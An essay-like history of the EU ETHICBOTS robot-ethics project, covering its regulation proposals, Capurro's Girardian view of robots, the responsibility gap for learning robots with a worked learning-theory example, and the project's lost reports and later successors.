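The authors suggest fitting robots with a "black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, which a special body of experts would examine after an accident to find out what went wrong. Developers and producers would set up this body as part of what the authors call "meta-regulation", in which the law fixes a framework and the industry works out the detailed steps. This would let the rules adapt to machines that nobody could foresee. But manufacturers would also be investigating accidents for which they might have to pay, and the authors do not discuss how to keep the investigators independent.

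Nagenborg and colleagues are open to making robots themselves follow ethical rules when this makes people safer, but they distrust the usual example, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. In February 2006 the German constitutional court had struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state may not use the deaths of innocent passengers as a means to save others. Nagenborg and colleagues conclude that no law could establish a general rule that a few people may be sacrificed for many, so no programmer could take such a rule from the law.

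They do not, however, insist that a human must make every serious decision. American courts had ruled in 1975 and 1981 that a pilot who failed to use the autopilot in a crisis might be negligent. Once a machine is clearly safer than a person at some task, refusing to let it do the task can be a fault.

### Whether regulation can work at all

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that governments could control technologies such as implants. Sick and rich people would want them, he argued, and there would be "many leaky places throughout the world" where enforcing the rules was not a priority.

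Nagenborg and colleagues give two replies. The first is that the same argument would justify giving up on controlling drugs and weapons. The second is that many rules already apply, so the practical question is whether they are suitable, or perhaps too strict. The first reply is strong, because a law can reduce harm without stopping every offender. The second does not quite answer Brooks, who was talking about enforcement abroad, not a shortage of rules in Europe.

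The article's own section on telepresence (acting at a distance through a machine) gives Brooks some support. A surgeon could use a robot in another country to perform a procedure that is legal there but illegal in the home countries of both surgeon and patient. A European researcher could use a robot to run an experiment outside the Union that would be forbidden inside it. The article presents these cases as open questions and does not claim that existing law can settle them. It also says that people should be able to tell when somebody is controlling a robot remotely, and perhaps from which country, because that may determine which data-protection law applies. Toys can raise similar problems. Germany had banned the sale of the "Teddycam", a toy bear with a hidden camera, and its telecommunications law forbids hiding surveillance equipment in everyday objects.

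They also consider other countries when they discuss work. Replacing people with robots can be good for human rights. For example, a United Nations committee had welcomed the use of robots instead of children as camel jockeys in Qatar. But they are wary of arguing in general that robots should take over inhumane work, because if only rich countries can afford the robots, people in poor countries will go on doing that work. They call this gap between rich and poor countries the "robotic divide".

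### Robots as masks of desire

Capurro co-wrote the article on regulation with three others. That article is about who must pay for the damage, but in his Pisa paper Capurro asks why people want to live with robots. The Italian version of the paper appeared in the University of Pisa's magazine in July 2007, with a subtitle that translates as "Robots, masks of human desire".

Capurro draws part of his answer from the French thinker René Girard, who held that people learn what to want by imitating the desires of others. Such imitation easily turns into envy and rivalry. Capurro finds two forms of envy involving robots. People may envy a robot's abilities, which encourages them to enhance their own bodies with implants, or they may envy other people who own robots, which raises a problem of social justice. Robots have no desires of their own to imitate, so people see in them what their makers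 wanted, and Capurro calls robots a mirror of shared cultural values.

Capurro also suggests that robots are both the good and the bad conscience of modern society. Talking about them lets people discuss what it means to be human, but it can also distract them from violations of the rights of actual human beings. He then questions his own use of "we", because a mostly male engineering culture designs the robots, and other people and cultures may not share its desires.

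The two papers also treat the Charter differently. The article on regulation cites the Charter's focus on human beings as a reason not to treat robots as persons. In Pisa, Capurro uses the Charter to raise questions about responsibility, personal data and implants, but adds that the massive use of robots may challenge its human-centred perspective. The positions are compatible because the article describes the law at the time, while the Pisa paper considers the future.

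The Pisa paper is much harder to turn into policy, because legislators can hardly regulate envy in the way they can require a black box. Girard's theory is also difficult to test, and Capurro offers no evidence that people who buy robot vacuum cleaners, for example, are imitating anyone's desire. The paper is more useful for the socio-ethical half of the method in D2, because Capurro asks, before anyone has been hurt by a machine, what its designers and buyers hope to get from it.

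## The extension, the final reports and the close, 2007–2008, and what remained

When the original contract period ended in October 2007, the consortium still had to deliver two reports to the Commission. D5 was to examine the case studies, and D6 was to recommend policy. Both are dated 2008.

Weber and colleagues outlined D5 in April 2007 and had first drafts in August. They wrote most of the parts between January and April 2008 and submitted the report on 29 April, one day before the extended contract ran out. Without the extra six months, the consortium would have had to submit early drafts.

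No official explanation for the extension has been found, and the CORDIS entry gives no reason. The Commission may have granted it because the reports were late, or the partners may have asked for more time on other grounds and then used it for writing.

D5 contains eight case studies: five in robotics, two in bionics and one in educational software. Some of the machines, such as surgical robots, were already in use in 2008, while others, such as aircraft that could fight without a human pilot's decisions, were further from use. The mixture suited the funding programme, whose aims included "early warning" as well as advice. A government can write rules for a cleaning robot at once, because people already know what it does. Less is known about autonomous combat aircraft, but a warning about them is more useful before an air force has bought them.

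### Why a learning robot is hard to predict

The best example of how the Naples philosophers worked is their discussion, in D5 and two articles, of who is responsible for what a learning robot does. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) started from the theory of machine learning and asked what anyone can know from it about a robot's future behaviour. In *Learning robots interacting with humans*, Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008) extended the analysis to personal robots, which would share people's homes.

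The theory they used concerns supervised learning, in which a machine receives examples with the correct answers attached and has to find a rule that also works for new cases. This is difficult because many rules fit the same examples.

Suppose a household robot must decide whether an object is safe to pick up by checking ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the object is small, hot or moving. Ten features allow 1,024 different situations. If the robot has seen the right answers for 200 of them, a rule could label the other 824 in any way without contradicting an example. For each unseen situation, exactly half of the rules that fit the examples label it "safe" and half label it "unsafe", so the examples alone give the robot no information about the right answer.

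To learn anything, the robot needs an assumption about what the right rule looks like. Its designers might assume, for example, that the rule is a simple list of conditions: pick the object up if it is small, dry and not moving. Each of the ten features is then required, forbidden or irrelevant, which leaves 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, possible rules. This is few enough for a mathematical guarantee. In a standard result from the theory that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded in 1984, a rule that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most

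(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

where N is the number of possible rules, m is the number of examples, and δ is the probability that the examples happened to be misleading. With 59,049 rules, 200 examples and a 5% chance of misleading examples, the formula gives an error rate of at most about 7%.

The guarantee holds only if the correct rule is in the designers' list and the robot meets the same mix of situations in use as in training. Santoro and colleagues call such assumptions "background hypotheses" and stress that they are conjectures. An engineer can have good reasons for them, but training data from the laboratory cannot establish that a stranger's kitchen will resemble the laboratory. The family may have a toddler, for example, or keep its knives somewhere the designers did not think of.

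Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. A robot that is wrong 7% of the time may make all its mistakes with harmless objects, or it may make them whenever it encounters a pan of hot oil. If the robot keeps learning after it is sold, the rule it follows in its second year may not be the one the manufacturer tested.

One precaution is to switch off learning before the robot leaves the factory, so that inspectors test the same rule that the customer gets. But a robot with fixed behaviour can't adapt to its owner's home and habits, which is the main reason for wanting a personal robot to learn. The original difficulty also remains, because the robot learned its fixed rule from a limited set of examples.

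### Who answers for the damage

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody seems to be responsible if a machine injures someone. People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The manufacturer of a learning robot can't foresee what it will learn in a customer's home, and the owner may understand the robot even less. Blaming the robot would be pointless because it is not a person.

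Marino and Tamburrini accept most of the premises, since their own analysis explains why prediction fails. But they deny that the conclusion follows, because control is not a condition for every kind of responsibility. They separate moral responsibility from liability, the legal duty to pay for damage. Moral blame usually depends on what somebody knew and could have prevented, but liability often doesn't. Parents may have to pay for damage their child does, even though nobody could trace a clear chain of causes from the upbringing to the damage. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. In both cases the law assigns the cost to someone, and a legislature can do the same for learning robots.

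The reply is convincing on compensation. It also uses the limits of prediction as a reason to hold manufacturers liable. A company that understands learning theory knows its robot is likely to make mistakes, even though it can't predict which ones, and chooses to sell it anyway. The company profits from the sale and can insure itself, whereas the person who is hurt has usually had no part in the decision.

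The moral side of Matthias's problem remains. Somebody who has lost an eye to a household robot may want to know who did wrong, as well as receive a payment from an insurer. If the manufacturer tested the robot carefully and the owner followed the instructions, it could be that nobody did. People already accept this for some accidents with medicines and cars, but it is harder to say whether they would accept it from a machine that appeared to choose its action.

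Borrowing old rules raises a related difficulty. According to Marino and Tamburrini, any policy on responsibility has to take into account that robots and softbots combine learning with autonomy, planning, reasoning and acting on their own initiative. People can therefore have "cognitive interactions" with them that they have never had with any other non-human system. This is a reason to be cautious about the comparison with dogs in the project's article on regulation. Dog owners can draw on a very long common experience of what dogs do, but a new owner of a robot that makes plans has no such experience and may trust it too much because it seems to understand.

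The mention of softbots is also important because the problem of learning cuts across the project's classification of technologies by how close the machine comes to the human body. A teaching program that adapts to its pupils also has to generalise from limited examples, as does a brain-computer interface, which typically learns from recordings which patterns of brain activity go with which commands. The teaching program's mistakes, however, do a different kind of harm. In their 2008 article on brain-computer interfaces, Federica Lucivero and Tamburrini were concerned about designs in which a robotic controller comes between the user's brain and the resulting movement. Such a controller can help a paralysed person move an artificial arm smoothly, but it can also limit the person's autonomy, because the machine does part of each movement. If the arm knocks somebody over, it may be impossible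 to tell whether the user intended the movement.

### The policy report and the lost website

D6 was the report meant for legislators. The Paderborn catalogue lists it under Weber and colleagues but has no copy of the text, and none has been found elsewhere. The full title is slightly informative, because it puts robotics first and includes bionics and software only where they converge with robotics, while the title of D5 simply lists the three fields. Nothing else about the recommendations is certain. Reconstructing them from D5 would be risky, since a consortium can agree on an analysis of combat aircraft or implants and still disagree about what the Union should do.

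D5 survived partly because somebody put a copy on a document-sharing website, although the consortium had marked it as restricted. It is now easier to obtain than the recommendations that were supposed to inform public policy.

The project's website has closed, as Capurro says in a note to the online introduction of his book on robot ethics. His survey of the field, *The Quest for Roboethics*, still refers readers to the "complete documentation" on the ETHICBOTS site, although he updated the survey's page until July 2020. The site probably also gave the public access to the knowledge base that the consortium had promised to build. If so, outsiders lost access to that as well as to the workshop abstracts. A web archive may have kept some of the pages, but no archived copy has been located.

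No final report is known either. The CORDIS entry for ETHICBOTS describes only what the applicants intended to do, whereas CORDIS holds a summary of the final report of ETICA, a similar European project that began a year after ETHICBOTS ended. The Commission may well have a final report for ETHICBOTS in its files, since projects normally had to submit one, but readers can't tell from the public database which of its promises the consortium kept.

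This has affected how people describe the project. Capurro took part in it and puts it first in his survey, which he presented at the University of Tsukuba in Japan in 2009 and at an engineering conference in Wollongong, Australia, in 2010. Yet his entry consists mainly of the six groups of issues and three kinds of integration from the original objectives. He reports no findings and instead refers readers to the missing website and his own paper.

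### The 2009 book

The most visible product after the project closed was *Ethics and Robotics*, which Capurro and Michael Nagenborg edited for a Heidelberg publisher in 2009. Members of the project wrote four of its nine chapters. Capurro, Jutta Weber and Tamburrini each wrote one, and Tamburrini wrote another with Edoardo Datteri. In his own chapter, Tamburrini approaches robot ethics from the philosophy of science, which was also the starting point of the work on learning robots.

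Some of the book's material was older. The chapters by Peter Asaro and Barbara Becker have the same titles as their articles in the December 2006 issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics*. Capurro used his 2007 Pisa paper, and a Mexican bioethics journal published a Spanish translation of it in 2010. The book therefore partly served to keep existing work in print, which proved useful once the website had gone.

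The book's choice of topics also differs from the project's. Three of its nine chapters are about war. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney wrote on the risks and ethics of military robots, Jürgen Altmann on preventive arms control for uncrewed vehicles, and Weber on human rights and the rhetoric of "ethical machines". The project's survey of regulation had found no common European rules on the design of military robots, which was a good reason to give the subject more space. Judging by the table of contents, however, no chapter deals mainly with implants or softbots, two of the three kinds of technology that ETHICBOTS set out to study.

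Nagenborg and colleagues' article on regulation also lasted and was reprinted in 2016. By then some of its legal details were out of date, but its approach of looking for existing rules that apply to robots before inventing new ones did not depend on those details.

### Later European projects

The closest successor in subject matter is ETICA, short for "Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications", which ran from April 2009 to May 2011 under the Union's next framework programme. It identified eleven emerging technologies, examined their ethical problems, ranked them and considered how governments could respond. The list in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* includes robotics, artificial intelligence, bioelectronics, neuroelectronics and "human/machine symbiosis", all of which ETHICBOTS had touched on, along with cloud computing and quantum computing, which it did not cover.

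Capurro and Nagenborg also worked on ETICA, so knowledge from ETHICBOTS could easily have passed to that project. But the overlap in topics is weak evidence that it did, because anyone listing emerging technologies in 2009 would have included robots and AI even without ETHICBOTS.

ETHICBOTS has a similar link to RoboLaw, a European project on robotics and law that began in 2012. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, which coordinated RoboLaw, and the University of Reading, a partner, had both belonged to the ETHICBOTS consortium. RoboLaw's website mentions ETHICBOTS only when describing the Reading team's previous experience. These connections are evidence of a continuing network of researchers, which a coordination action was supposed to create, but not evidence that RoboLaw's lawyers used anything from D5 or D6.

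The project's influence on European policy is even harder to establish. De Pagter (2023) describes how the Commission came to stress ethics in its strategy for robotics and AI, especially trust and "human-centred" technology. ETHICBOTS had used similar language about fundamental rights and responsible research more than ten years earlier. But the same wording could also have come from other ethics research the Commission funded or from its own ethics group, both of which it had drawn on since before the project began. A Commission document that cited D6 and adopted one of its recommendations would be much better evidence, but none is known.
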